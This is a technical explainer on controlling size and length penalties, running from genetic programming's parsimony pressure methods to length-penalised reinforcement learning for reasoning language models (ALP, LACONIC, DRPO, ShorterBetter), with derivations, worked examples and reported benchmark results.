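A system can recalculate the coefficient during a run instead of keeping it fixed. Zhang and Mühlenbein did this for GP in *Balancing Accuracy and Parsimony in Genetic Programming* (1995). They scored each program with one term for error and one for complexity, and tied the weight of the complexity term to the population's current error. They wanted small programs without losing the diversity that a population needs to reach the desired accuracy. They tested the method by evolving sigma-pi neural networks, whose units sum products of their inputs, on benchmark tasks and a real medical diagnosis problem. Poli and colleagues credit the adaptive coefficient with some benefits, but say that most GP systems still used a constant one in 2008.

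Error is an indirect guide for controlling size, because two populations with the same error may be growing at different speeds. Covariant parsimony pressure sets the penalty based on the growth itself.

### Covariant parsimony pressure

Poli and McPhee (2008), in *Covariant Parsimony Pressure for Genetic Programming*, start from their equation for average program size. Under symmetric crossover, the expected average in the next generation is the average size of the programs that selection picks. To turn this into a coefficient, one has to know how selection depends on fitness. The simplest case is fitness-proportional selection, in which a program's chance of becoming a parent is its share of the population's total fitness. (Higher fitness is better here, unlike the total error in the earlier examples.) In a population of N programs with average fitness f̄ and average size μ, the expected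 change in average size is then

$$E[\Delta\mu]=\frac{1}{N\bar f}\sum_i \ell_i f_i-\mu=\frac{\text{Cov}(\ell,f)}{\bar f}$$

The covariance is calculated by multiplying each program's difference from the average size by its difference from the average fitness, then averaging the products. It is positive when larger programs tend to be fitter. The formula is a case of Price's theorem, a result from evolutionary biology about how selection changes the average of a trait.

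Parsimony pressure replaces each fitness f with f − cℓ, where c is the coefficient and ℓ the program's size. The expected change becomes

$$E[\Delta\mu]=\frac{\text{Cov}(\ell,f)-c\,\text{Var}(\ell)}{\bar f-c\mu}$$

where Var(ℓ) is the variance of the sizes. The change is zero when c = Cov(ℓ,f)/Var(ℓ). The system can calculate both quantities from the current population, so it resets c every generation.

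Take five programs with sizes from 10 to 50 nodes:

| Size | Fitness | Chance of selection | Fitness − 0.07 × size | Chance of selection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 11 | 17.7% | 10.3 | 20.0% |
| 20 | 12 | 19.4% | 10.6 | 20.6% |
| 30 | 12 | 19.4% | 9.9 | 19.2% |
| 40 | 13 | 21.0% | 10.2 | 19.8% |
| 50 | 14 | 22.6% | 10.5 | 20.4% |

The programs have an average size of 30 nodes and an average fitness of 12.4. The covariance of size and fitness is 14, and the variance of size is 200. Without a penalty, the average program should grow by 14/12.4, or 1.13 nodes, in the next generation. With a penalty per node, c, of 14/200, or 0.07, the expected growth is zero.

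This c is also the slope of the straight line that best predicts fitness from size. The predicted fitness of a 20-node program is 11.7. The 20-node program in the table has 12, so it becomes the most likely parent. The 30-node program falls 0.4 below the line and becomes the least likely. Selection still rewards quality, but relative to what is usual for a program of that size.

A constant coefficient becomes too strong as fitness values converge. Suppose that later in the run the sizes are the same but the fitness values have converged to 13.8, 13.9, 13.9, 14.0 and 14.1. The covariance has dropped to 1.4, so the formula gives a coefficient of 0.007, which is enough to stop growth. If c had stayed at 0.07, the average program would shrink by about 1.06 nodes per generation.

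The user can also ask for a change in size. Setting the expected change to Δ instead of zero and solving for c gives

$$c=\frac{\text{Cov}(\ell,f)-\Delta\bar f}{\text{Var}(\ell)-\Delta\mu}$$

In the first example, growth of one node needs a c of about 0.009, and shrinkage of one node needs about 0.115.

### How well it controls size

Poli and McPhee report tight control of average size in their experiments, even when the target rose and fell during a run. *A Field Guide to Genetic Programming* plots runs of several versions of the method over 500 generations on the 6-multiplexer problem, in which a program must use two address bits to select one of four data bits. One set of runs had a constant target average of 150 nodes, another had a target that followed a sine wave between 100 and 200 nodes, and a third had a target that grew by one node every generation. A fourth had no size control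 until the average reached 250 nodes, and then held it there. The last set simply used c = Cov(ℓ,f)/Var(ℓ), and its average size drifted somewhat but did not grow out of control.

The drift makes sense because the formula holds average size steady only in expectation. A real population is a finite sample, so its average misses the expected value a little each generation. The basic rule then starts from the new average, so it never corrects the miss. If the sizes of 1,000 new programs have a standard deviation of 14 nodes, their average will typically miss by about 0.45 nodes. Over 500 generations, independent misses of that size would add up to about 10 nodes. A rule with an explicit target of 150 nodes would correct each miss in the following generation.

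These plots show program size but not fitness, so readers can't tell from them how much the control reduces solution quality. The user still has to choose a sensible size. A population held at its starting size may never contain a program large enough to solve the problem. The version that first lets programs grow to 250 nodes reduces that risk.

The derivation also depends on the selection method. Under tournament selection, which is more common in GP, only the ranking matters. If each tournament draws two of the five programs at random, with repeats allowed, the expected average size without a penalty rises from 30 to 37.6 nodes. That is an increase of 7.6, compared with 1.13 under fitness-proportional selection. With c at 0.07, the expected average falls slightly, to 29.2, whereas under fitness-proportional selection it would hold steady. Price's theorem still applies to tournaments, but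 the covariance has to be between size and the chance of selection. The penalty changes that chance in jumps, as programs swap ranks.

Fitness-proportional selection doesn't work if a program's adjusted fitness is negative. If every fitness value in the table were 10 lower, the covariance would still be 14 and c still 0.07, but the 30-node program would have an adjusted fitness of −0.1, which is meaningless as a share of the total.

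The formula controls only the average program size. A population of 30-node programs has the same average as one split evenly between 1-node and 59-node programs, so controlling the whole distribution of sizes takes a different method.

Other papers have reused the approach for different purposes. *Overfitting detection and adaptive covariant parsimony pressure for symbolic regression* adjusts the pressure to reduce overfitting, assuming that controlling program length will help. It looks for overfitting by correlating the fitness of all the programs on the training data with their fitness on separate validation data. *Covariant Tarpeian Method for Bloat Control in Genetic Programming* (Poli, 2010) extends the approach to a control that randomly rejects larger programs.

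### The same balance in reinforcement learning

A similar balance holds for a language model under a simplified update. The derivation below is meant only to compare the two fields and does not come from any of the papers discussed here.

Suppose that training on one prompt multiplies the probability of each possible response by exp(η × reward), where η is a small step size, and then rescales the probabilities so that they add up to 1. Let the reward be r − cL, where r is the task reward, L the number of tokens and c the price per token. The average length after the update is

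$$\bar L(\eta)=\frac{\sum_o \pi(o)\,L(o)\,e^{\eta(r(o)-cL(o))}}{\sum_o \pi(o)\,e^{\eta(r(o)-cL(o))}}$$

where π(o) is the probability of response o before the update. Differentiating with respect to η and setting η to zero gives the initial rate of change:

$$\frac{d\bar L}{d\eta}\Big|_{\eta=0}=\text{Cov}(L,r)-c\,\text{Var}(L)$$

This is the numerator of the GP formula with tokens in place of nodes, so the per-token penalty that holds length steady is again Cov(L,r)/Var(L). Adding a constant to every reward has no effect here, but adding one to every fitness value in GP changes how fast programs grow, because the GP formula also divides by average fitness.

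The formula can set a price that discourages correct answers. The hard problem with eight answers of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens, of which only the four longest are correct, is again an example. If all eight answers are equally likely, the covariance between length and reward is 1,000 and the variance of length is 5.25 million, so a price of about 0.00019 per token would hold the average length steady. But above 0.00014, the longest correct answer already has a negative advantage. On this prompt, the trainer can prevent growth only by making a correct solution less likely. If all eight answers are correct, the covariance is zero and any positive price reduces the average length.

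The penalty coefficient should be calculated from the covariance between length and reward within each prompt, because pooling answers across prompts can give it the wrong sign. Suppose a model gives two correct answers to an easy problem, of 500 and 700 tokens, and two answers to a hard one, a wrong one of 4,000 tokens and a correct one of 6,000. Across all four answers, the covariance is −300, which suggests that training will shorten the responses. But within the prompts, the covariances are 0 and +500, so the idealised update lengthens them.

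Real GRPO differs from the idealised version in several ways. It changes weights that all responses share, so reinforcing one response also alters the probability of others, including answers to other prompts. It makes its estimates from only a handful of rollouts. Clipping and dividing by the standard deviation and by response length also change how strongly the price acts. The formula can therefore suggest whether length will rise or fall, but a trainer could not rely on it to set an exact price. Published methods for language models use other signals.

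### Charging more on prompts the model can solve

Adaptive Length Penalty (ALP) is the method from *Just Enough Thinking*, the 2025 paper that tested two very small penalty weights. It makes the price depend on how often the model solves the prompt. Nohara and colleagues give its reward as

$$R=c-\beta\, n\,\max\!\left(a,\frac{1}{G}\right)$$

where c is again 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, n is the number of tokens, a is the fraction of the G rollouts for this prompt that are correct, and β sets the overall strength. With eight rollouts and β at 0.00001, a prompt that the model always solves has a price of 0.00001 per token. A prompt that it solves once in eight tries has a price of 0.00000125. An unsolved prompt has this same minimum price, because 1/G prevents the price from falling to zero.

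This reduces the penalty on hard problems, where a fixed penalty per token deducts the most reward. Under ALP, a 9,000-token answer to a problem the model solves once in eight tries is penalized about as much as a 1,125-token answer to one it always solves. The penalty can also rise during training while β stays the same. If the model goes from one correct answer in eight to eight on a prompt, the penalty per token becomes eight times as large. LASER, another length-based reward for reasoning models, also accounts for how difficult the prompt is for the model.

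GRPO's standardisation can undo the effect of scaling the length penalty by solve rate. The penalty per token is β in a group where every answer is correct and β/8 in a group where every answer is wrong. Both factors cancel when the trainer divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, so the easiest and hardest prompts end up with equally strong pressure on length. The solve rate still matters in mixed groups. Standardisation probably also explains how the very small weights in *Just Enough Thinking* can have any effect. With β at 0.0000001, a 10,000-token answer loses at most 0.001 of its reward, which would hardly matter if the trainer did not enlarge the differences between rewards.

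Nohara and colleagues based their training on DAPO, which leaves out groups whose answers all agree, so their runs should have avoided this problem. ALP was the penalty with which Qwen3-4B-Base beat its unpenalised counterpart on AIME 2024. The model trained for 320 steps on the DAPO-Math-17k problems, with a limit of 16,000 tokens per response. The AIME result came from the best of several values of β, and the team concludes that the best penalty strength varies across methods and models. ALP adapts the penalty to each prompt, but someone still has to tune its overall strength.

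The measured solve rate is also noisy. If a model solves a prompt half the time, the fraction correct among eight rollouts has a standard deviation of 0.18, so the price will often be a third too high or too low. The floor also biases the price upward on hard prompts. If the true solve rate is 10%, there is a 43% chance that all eight rollouts fail, and ALP then sets the price as if one had been correct. This makes the average price 0.154β instead of 0.1β, about 50% higher.

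### Accuracy as the signal

A trainer can set one price for the whole model and let it follow accuracy. A-DLP, a method by Su and Cardie, uses the gap between the model's accuracy and that of a reference model. A simple rule of this kind is

$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\big(0,\ \lambda+\eta\,(a-a_{\text{ref}})\big)$$

where λ is the price per token, a the current accuracy, a_ref the reference accuracy and η the step size. While the model is more accurate than the reference, the price rises and responses get shorter. When accuracy falls below the reference, the price comes down.

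Under this rule, a positive price stays constant only when accuracy equals the reference. If training would have raised a model's accuracy from 60% to 65% and the reference is 60%, the rule keeps raising the price until the five-point gain is gone. This suits a developer who wants the shortest responses at a given accuracy much better than one who wants the highest possible accuracy, unless the reference rises too.

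λ also falls slowly. If η is 0.0001 and accuracy is 65%, λ rises by 0.000005 per step and reaches 0.0001 after 20 steps. If accuracy then drops to 58% and stays there, λ falls by only 0.000002 per step, so the penalty takes another 50 steps to disappear. Accuracy can also fall for reasons unrelated to length, such as an unstable update, and the rule would lower λ then too.

### LACONIC and the average budget

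Other developers know their token budget but not how strong a length penalty they need to meet it. *LACONIC* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lets the user set a budget B and finds the penalty strength during training. It aims to maximise task reward while keeping the average response length at or below B. Individual responses may be longer, so a model can use more tokens on an olympiad problem if it uses fewer on arithmetic.

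The standard way to solve such a problem is to add a Lagrange multiplier, a price on breaking the constraint that rises while the constraint is broken and falls while there is room to spare. Each rollout gets the reward

$$\ell=r-\lambda\,\max\!\left(\frac{L-B}{B},\,0\right)$$

where r is the task reward, L the response's length and λ the multiplier. GRPO then standardises these rewards and updates the model as usual. After each step the trainer also updates the multiplier:

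$$\lambda_{\text{new}}=\min\Big(\Lambda,\ \max\big(0,\ \lambda_{\text{old}}+\eta\,\tfrac{\bar L-B}{B}\big)\Big)$$

where L̄ is the average length in the current batch and Λ is a ceiling. With a budget of 2,000 tokens, an average of 3,000 and η at 0.002, λ rises by 0.001 in a step. If λ is 0.2, a 3,000-token response loses 0.1 of its reward and a 1,500-token response loses nothing. Once λ returns to zero, training is ordinary GRPO again.

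The two formulas treat short responses differently. In the reward, a response under the budget counts as zero excess, so shortening it further doesn't increase the reward. In the multiplier's update, short responses pull the average down and offset long ones. If the update also counted them as zero excess, it could never be negative, so λ would never fall.

To protect correct answers, the team recommends a ceiling of Λ = B/(L_max − B), where B is the length budget and L_max is the maximum response length. At that value, the longest possible correct answer gets a reward of zero, the same as a wrong answer within the budget. Training allowed 4,000 tokens per response, so the formula gives a ceiling of 1 for a budget of 2,000 and 0.6 for a budget of 1,500.

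LACONIC divides advantages by the standard deviation of each group's rewards, so the multiplier λ has less effect than the formulas suggest. Take four correct answers of 1,000, 2,000, 3,000 and 4,000 tokens and a budget of 2,000. Their advantages are +0.90, +0.90, −0.30 and −1.51 whether λ is 0.01 or 1. When every answer in a group is correct, it matters whether λ is above zero, but its size makes little difference. If none of those answers exceeds the budget, all the rewards are equal and the group exerts no pressure on length.

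Removing the cutoff at the budget removes that safeguard. Liu, Zhao and colleagues tested a version whose length penalty kept falling below the budget, so that shorter was always better. Early in training, response length collapsed, outputs became degenerate and reward dropped sharply. The run partly recovered but ended with 47.4% accuracy and 3,281 tokens per response in testing, compared with 48.3% and 2,119 tokens for the version with the cutoff.

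### What LACONIC achieved

Liu, Zhao and colleagues trained two 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning models on about 40,000 competition-style mathematics problems, DeepScaleR-1.5B for 300 steps and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B for 500. They tested the results on AIME 2024, MATH, Minerva and OlympiadBench, allowing up to 32,000 tokens per response. The averages over the four benchmarks were:

| Model and further training | Accuracy | Tokens |
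|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B, no further training | 51.1% | 5,176 |
| GRPO | 48.4% | 3,484 |
| Arora and Zanette's fixed penalty | 47.2% | 3,277 |
| LACONIC, budget 2,000 | 50.3% | 2,462 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, no further training | 46.7% | 9,940 |
| GRPO | 44.5% | 4,892 |
| Arora and Zanette's fixed penalty | 43.6% | 4,382 |
| LACONIC, budget 1,500 | 44.6% | 2,914 |

LACONIC's length reductions of 52% and 71% are relative to the original models. Plain GRPO, which has no length penalty, cut length by 33% and 51%, presumably because the 4,000-token limit in training left long answers unfinished. GRPO is therefore a fairer baseline for measuring the effect of the adaptive penalty, and LACONIC used 29% and 40% fewer tokens than GRPO at the same or better accuracy. The closest rival, an iterative pruning method called ThinkPrune, reached 49.7% accuracy with 2,819 tokens on the first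 model, a gap from LACONIC of about half a point in accuracy and 13% in length.

The first model's average accuracy fell by only 0.8 points, but the change varied by benchmark. Accuracy fell by 4.0 points on AIME and 3.0 on OlympiadBench, hardly changed on MATH, and rose by 4.1 on Minerva. AIME has only 30 problems, so its drop is little more than one problem. Still, the losses came on the two benchmarks where the original model wrote the longest responses, as one would expect if the budget removed some reasoning that hard problems needed.

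The team also varied the budget on DeepScaleR-1.5B without changing anything else:

| Budget | Average accuracy | Average tokens | AIME 2024 accuracy | AIME 2024 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 50.3% | 2,462 | 34.8% | 3,976 |
| 1,750 | 49.1% | 2,410 | 31.2% | 3,803 |
| 1,500 | 48.3% | 2,119 | 29.6% | 3,458 |
| 1,000 | 47.1% | 1,643 | 28.1% | 2,665 |

During training, average length quickly fell below each budget and then stayed near it. In testing, average length exceeded every budget, by 64% for the smallest. The constraint applies to the training problems and the training limit, so a developer who needs 1,000 tokens per answer in use can't simply set B to 1,000. Accuracy also fell with every cut in the budget. The method finds the penalty for a chosen length, but the developer still has to choose the length.

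On GPQA, LSAT and MMLU, which test general knowledge and logic, LACONIC used 44% fewer tokens than GRPO and scored 31.7%, compared with 32.3% for GRPO. Because the model wrote fewer tokens, training was 19% faster and used 22% less memory.

Liu, Zhao and colleagues prove that, under idealised updates, the accuracy lost by ignoring responses below the budget is at most B/L_max, the budget divided by the length limit. In their own setting, with a budget of 2,000 tokens and a limit of 4,000, the loss could be up to 50 percentage points, so the guarantee is weak. It becomes useful when the limit is many times the budget.

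A single average budget may not fit the needs of each prompt. Under a budget of 2,000 tokens, an easy question that needs 300 can take 1,900 without any penalty, while a hard one that needs 3,000 is penalized whenever λ is positive. ALP, by contrast, distinguishes between prompts but gives the user no direct control over average length.

### Lag and oscillation

LACONIC's multiplier, λ, accumulates past errors, so it can overshoot. Suppose a model's average length would rise by 20 tokens per step without a penalty, and the penalty reduces it by 200λ tokens per step. Length would then hold steady at λ = 0.1. If training starts with an average of 3,000 tokens, a budget of 2,000, λ at zero and η at 0.002, length rises for nearly 70 steps, to about 3,700 tokens, while λ climbs to 0.1. Length falls back to 2,000 around step 180, but by then λ is about 0.22, so length keeps falling by roughly 25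 tokens per step. It reaches the low hundreds near step 290 before rising again.

In this model, output length overshoots less when the multiplier updates faster. With η at 0.01, length falls to a minimum of about 750 tokens near step 120, although λ swings more widely. Liu, Zhao and colleagues tried step sizes of 0.001, 0.002 and 0.01 in actual training and found similar behaviour once the runs had settled. But they also lowered the ceiling on λ for the largest step size, so the test does not isolate the effect of η.

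Their runs settled near the budget, which suggests that real training damps the swings this simple model predicts. The task reward is probably one source of damping. When responses become too short, longer attempts succeed more often, and the covariance between length and reward pushes length back up. The cutoff in LACONIC's cost also helps, because the pressure stops once all of a group's responses are within the budget.

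Covariant parsimony pressure and ALP avoid this kind of lag by recalculating the price from the current population or group, but every measurement error then directly affects the price. A GP population of 1,000 programs gives a fairly good estimate of a covariance, but eight rollouts give a poor estimate of a solve rate.

Adjusting the length penalty based on accuracy across a whole batch uses more data, though often not enough. If a model's true accuracy is 60%, its measured accuracy on 128 independent answers has a standard deviation of 4.3 percentage points, which is larger than the differences the rule needs to detect. Averaging over ten steps reduces this to 1.4 points, but the penalty then depends partly on answers from up to ten steps earlier, when the model may have been writing at a different length.

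## Letting length decide only between equally good outputs

Whatever price a trainer sets on length, a large enough saving in size can still outweigh a difference in quality. Lexicographic parsimony pressure rules this out. It compares programs by fitness first and by size only when their fitness is equal, just as alphabetical order depends on the second letter of a word only when the first letters match. In tournament selection, the system takes three steps:

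1. Draw a few programs at random and keep those with the best raw fitness.
2. If several remain, keep the smallest.
3. If there is still a tie, pick one at random.

In the x² + x example, `(* x x)` now always beats the padded nine-node program, because it has the same error and fewer nodes. The nine-node program still beats `(+ x x)`, which has an error of 8, and would do so at any length.

The rule has no coefficient to tune. It uses only the order of the fitness values, so measuring error in millimetres instead of metres does not change the result.

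### How linear pressure approaches the same rule

Under linear pressure, if one unit of error counts as much as x nodes, a larger program with a smaller error wins when x times the difference in error exceeds the difference in size. As x grows, a smaller difference in error is enough. Once x exceeds the largest difference in size divided by the smallest non-zero difference in error, linear pressure selects the same winners as the lexicographic rule.

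The errors in the x² + x example are whole numbers, so two different errors differ by at least 1. If no program has more than 500 nodes, setting x to 500 or more gives the lexicographic order. In Luke and Panait's comparison, x = 1024 was one of the settings that worked on all four problems. At that setting, the two rules would rank two programs differently only if their sizes differed by more than 1,024 nodes.

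The lexicographic rule and linear pressure differ much more when fitness is continuous. Suppose a mutation changes the 0 in the nine-node program to 0.001, giving `(+ (* x x) (* 0.001 (+ x 9)))`. Its total error falls from 6 to 5.976. The lexicographic rule now prefers it to `(* x x)`, although the six extra nodes remove only 0.4% of the error. Linear pressure prefers `(* x x)` as long as the weight on error is below 250. At a weight of 32, the scores are 195 for `(* x x)` and about 200 for the larger program.

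### When ties are common and when they are rare

Luke and Panait, who devised the lexicographic method, found that it worked well on problems where many programs have the same fitness. It failed on symbolic regression, the task of finding a formula that fits a set of numbers.

The number of possible scores explains much of this. Suppose a program has to decide whether five bits contain an even number of ones. There are 32 possible inputs, so a population of 1,000 programs can have at most 33 different scores, from 0 to 32 correct. Two programs will often tie, and the smaller program can then be selected. In symbolic regression, fitness is usually a sum of errors measured in decimals. Two programs that behave differently almost never tie, and adding a few nodes can nearly always reduce the error slightly.

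The lexicographic rule therefore discourages code that has no effect, such as a branch multiplied by zero, but not code that has almost no effect. Linear pressure can penalize both, which helps explain why it was the method that improved on depth limiting across all four problems with a single setting.

### Treating nearby fitness values as ties

Bucketing creates ties when too few programs have equal fitness. The system sorts the population from worst to best and divides it into groups called buckets. It then treats all the programs in a bucket as equally fit, so when two of them compete, the smaller one wins.

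In direct bucketing, the user chooses the number of buckets and the system gives each one roughly the same number of programs. In ratio bucketing, the user chooses a ratio instead. With a ratio of one half, the worst half of the population goes into the lowest bucket, the worst half of the remainder into the next, and so on. Under both versions, programs with exactly the same fitness always share a bucket. For eight programs, four direct buckets and a ratio of one half give:

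| Total error | Nodes | Direct bucket | Ratio bucket |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.0 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| 8.2 | 12 | 1 | 1 |
| 7.5 | 30 | 2 | 1 |
| 7.1 | 8 | 2 | 1 |
| 6.0 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| 5.976 | 9 | 3 | 2 |
| 2.4 | 15 | 4 | 3 |
| 0.3 | 40 | 4 | 4 |

Both versions put the three-node program with an error of 6.0 in the same bucket as the nine-node program, so the smaller program wins again. Direct bucketing also treats errors of 2.4 and 0.3 as equal, so the best program in the population loses to a smaller one with eight times the error, but ratio bucketing leaves the best program in its own bucket. Under ratio bucketing, size strongly affects selection among poor programs and has very little effect among good ones, where a small gain is more likely to be progress towards a solution.

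In Luke and Panait's tests, ratio bucketing partly fixed the failure on symbolic regression. The user no longer has to decide how many nodes a unit of fitness is worth, but must set a new parameter for how coarse the ranking should be.

### Penalties that apply only to correct answers

A lexicographic rule suits reasoning models trained on checkable answers because ties are common. With rewards of only 1 and 0, at least four of any eight rollouts have the same reward. Trainers usually penalise length only when the answer is correct, and some apply the penalty only late in training. This differs slightly from the GP rule, which also prefers the smaller of two equally bad programs, because wrong answers all receive zero regardless of length. The change is sensible for a language model, which could otherwise learn to give up quickly on hard problems.

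Arora and Zanette use the reward

$$r = c\,\big(1-\alpha f(n)\big),\qquad f(n)=\sigma\!\left(\frac{n-\text{mean}}{\text{std}}\right)$$

where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, n is the number of tokens, and α sets the strength. The mean and standard deviation cover only the correct answers to the same prompt. The function σ is the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. An answer of average length has f = 0.5, and an unusually long one approaches 1.

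If three correct answers have 800, 900 and 1,000 tokens and α is 0.2, their rewards are 0.95, 0.90 and 0.85. Correct answers of 8,000, 9,000 and 10,000 tokens to a harder problem would get the same rewards. Unlike a fixed penalty per token, the formula therefore does not penalise hard problems more heavily.

It also guarantees the lexicographic order between right and wrong answers. Since f is always below 1, a correct answer of any length earns more than 1 − α, which exceeds the zero a wrong answer earns as long as α is below 1. Arora and Zanette also prove that maximising this reward gives perfect accuracy if the model can represent any distribution over responses and every prompt has a correct response within the model's reach. The proof covers only the ideal end point of training, not what a real model loses on the way there.

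They trained on 3,200 mathematics problems with eight responses to each. With α at 0.2, the 7-billion-parameter model used 77% fewer tokens on GSM8K and 22% fewer on AIME 2024 than the same model trained with α at 0, so the reduction was largest on the easiest problems. With α at 0.4, length fell very quickly and accuracy dropped more. They suspect the model did not have time to adapt.

They also tried a method much closer to a GP tournament, in which they generated eight solutions per problem and fine-tuned the model on the shortest correct one. Both this and training on pairs of the longest and shortest correct solutions did worse than cutting off the original model's answers at a token limit. Evidently, how the model learns from the selected solutions matters as well as which ones are selected.

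### Why long correct answers can still count as failures

A correct answer can outscore every wrong answer and still fall below its group's average reward, which gives it a negative advantage in GRPO.

Let p be the fraction of correct answers in the group, f_mean the average of f over the correct ones, and f_max its value for the longest. Wrong answers add nothing, so the group's average reward is p(1 − αf_mean). The longest correct answer earns 1 − αf_max, and its advantage is negative when

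$$p>\frac{1-\alpha f_{\max}}{1-\alpha f_{\text{mean}}}$$

Take f_mean as 0.5 and f_max as 0.82, which is the value for an answer one and a half standard deviations longer than average. The threshold then depends on α:

| α | Threshold for p | Groups of eight in which the longest correct answer gets a negative advantage |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 98% | 8 correct |
| 0.1 | 97% | 8 correct |
| 0.2 | 93% | 8 correct |
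| 0.4 | 84% | 7 or 8 correct |
| 0.9 | 48% | 4 or more correct |

*DRPO* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) calls these negative advantages the root cause of the accuracy lost under length penalties. In its example, three of six responses are correct, and they have 2,000, 2,500 and 4,000 tokens. Without a penalty, the 4,000-token response has an advantage of +1. With the penalty, the three correct responses have rewards of 0.73, 0.60 and 0.20, and the advantage of the 4,000-token response falls to −0.17.

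The example overstates the problem for Arora and Zanette's method. Its rewards match their formula with α at 1, which is outside the range they allow and more than twice the largest value they tried. For those six responses, the advantage stays positive until α passes about 0.9. Another of the team's examples is more realistic, with α at 0.4 and eight correct answers out of ten. Its longest correct answer has 6,400 tokens, while most of the others have 1,200 to 2,800. That extreme length is enough to make the answer's advantage negative, but only slightly, at −0.02.

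With moderate coefficients and groups of eight, the negative advantages fall mostly in groups where every answer is correct. In those groups the model has already solved the problem in fewer tokens, and the pressure toward shorter answers is intended. It may still do harm if the model learns to stop early on easy problems and then does the same on hard ones.

The strength of the pressure toward shorter answers matters as well as its direction. Arora and Zanette leave out GRPO's division by the standard deviation, which would cancel α in groups where every answer is correct. When they restored it as a test, responses shortened rapidly and training accuracy dropped sharply. Both versions rank the answers identically, so the ranking cannot explain the drop in accuracy.

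### DRPO's separate treatment of right and wrong

DRPO (Decoupled Reward Policy Optimization) keeps wrong answers out of the calculation for correct ones. It builds on DisCO, an earlier method that raises the likelihood of correct answers and lowers the likelihood of wrong ones, paying most attention to the wrong answers that the model finds most likely. DRPO adds a weight to each correct answer:

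$$\omega_i=\frac{\exp(\ell_i/\lambda)}{\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\exp(\ell_j/\lambda)},\qquad \ell_i=1-\frac{n_i}{C}$$

where k is the number of correct answers in the group, n their length in tokens and C the maximum length. The weights average 1 and are always positive. In this formula, unlike the earlier ones, a smaller λ means stronger pressure on length. With C at 8,000, the three correct answers from the team's example have these weights:

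| λ | 2,000 tokens | 2,500 tokens | 4,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infinite (DisCO) | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 1.21 | 1.06 | 0.73 |
| 0.2 | 1.49 | 1.09 | 0.43 |
| 0.1 | 1.86 | 0.99 | 0.15 |

If only one answer in a group is correct, its weight is 1 whatever its length, so a rare success on a hard problem keeps its full influence. If several are correct, the longest may keep very little weight, because at λ = 0.1 every additional 800 tokens divides the weight by 2.7. Even an answer with a positive weight may not become more common. The probabilities of all responses must sum to 1, so if every answer in a group is correct and the short ones have larger weights, the long ones become less likely.

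Li, Chen and colleagues trained three distilled DeepSeek-R1 models for 1,000 steps on about 40,000 mathematics problems. They allowed 8,000 tokens per response in both training and testing, and averaged accuracy over GSM8K, MATH-500, OlympiadBench and AIME. For each method they report the setting with the best efficiency score. In the table, HAPO is a method that compares each answer with the shortest correct one the model has produced so far for the same problem:

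| Method | 1.5B model | 7B model | 8B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arora and Zanette | 56.7%, 2,531 tokens | 69.2%, 2,649 tokens | 61.9%, 2,249 tokens |
| ALP | 60.6%, 3,494 tokens | 67.9%, 2,170 tokens | 63.7%, 2,358 tokens |
| HAPO | 53.4%, 1,791 tokens | 59.6%, 1,717 tokens | 59.5%, 1,981 tokens |
| DRPO | 62.4%, 1,527 tokens | 71.4%, 1,502 tokens | 69.0%, 1,758 tokens |

DRPO was the most accurate and the shortest on all three models. Some of its lead comes from DisCO. On the 7-billion-parameter model, the team's figures imply about 73% accuracy for DisCO with no length term and about 70% for Arora and Zanette's training with α at 0. DRPO still does better when each method is compared with its own unpenalised version, which is a fairer comparison. It cut length by 51% and lost 2.6% of its accuracy, while Arora and Zanette's penalty cut length by 38% and lost 7.1%. Their result appears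 to come from α = 0.4, the setting that penalises long correct answers most heavily.

The results support DRPO as a method more strongly than they support the team's diagnosis. DRPO replaces the whole training objective, so the comparison cannot show how much of the improvement comes from keeping the signs positive.

The benefit was also uneven. On GSM8K, the 1.5-billion-parameter model went from 1,563 tokens to 356 and lost only 1.1% of its accuracy. On AIME, the same setting had an efficiency score of −0.73. The score is the fraction of length saved minus ten times the fraction of accuracy lost, so the model lost more than 7% of its AIME accuracy, and the more length it saved, the larger that loss must have been. Although the method protects the sign of long correct answers, the penalty still reduced accuracy most on hard problems. On logic puzzles, by contrast, DRPO cut length by a third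 with no loss of accuracy.

### ShorterBetter

Another correct-only idea uses the shortest correct answer as a target. Yi, Wang and Li (2025), in *ShorterBetter*, find the shortest correct answer in each group, call its length the Sample Optimal Length, and charge every response for its distance from it:

$$r=\alpha c-\beta\,|n-n^*|$$

Here n* is the target length. If no answer is correct, n* is the average length of the group, so the reward does not push incorrect answers to be shorter or longer overall. The target changes with the problem and the model, so it does not have to be set by hand. When a problem takes the model at least 3,000 tokens to solve, the target is at least 3,000 tokens.

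Unlike Arora and Zanette's reward, this one does not keep correct answers ahead of wrong ones. The team's settings include α = 2 and β = 0.001, so a correct answer more than 2,000 tokens over the target scores below a wrong answer of exactly the target length. Take the four responses from the Kimi example:

| Tokens | Answer | Reward | Advantage in GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | Wrong | −1 | −0.33 |
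| 2,000 | Correct | +2 | +1.67 |
| 4,000 | Wrong | −2 | −1.00 |
| 5,000 | Correct | −1 | −0.33 |

The 5,000-token correct answer gets the same advantage as the 1,000-token wrong one. In DRPO's group of ten, ShorterBetter's formula gives the 6,400-token correct answer an advantage of −2.53, lower than the −0.35 and −0.28 it gives the two wrong answers.

Even so, the reported results are good. Yi and colleagues trained their 7-billion-parameter model for only 200 steps, with α at 2, and tested it with one response per problem and a limit of 16,000 tokens:

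| Benchmark | Original model | ShorterBetter | Arora and Zanette |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME | 36.7%, 11,382 tokens | 53.3%, 5,288 tokens | 50.0%, 8,821 tokens |
| Olympiad | 52.0%, 7,762 tokens | 50.7%, 3,410 tokens | 53.9%, 5,544 tokens |
| AMC | 66.3%, 7,414 tokens | 75.9%, 2,580 tokens | 72.3%, 4,596 tokens |
| Minerva | 40.8%, 5,034 tokens | 44.1%, 1,341 tokens | 40.4%, 2,796 tokens |

ShorterBetter cut output length by at least half on every benchmark, and its accuracy fell on only one. The seemingly large accuracy gain on AIME is probably about five problems out of 30, on a single attempt at each. The original model averaged over 11,000 tokens, so some of the gain probably comes from ShorterBetter finishing within the token limit more often.

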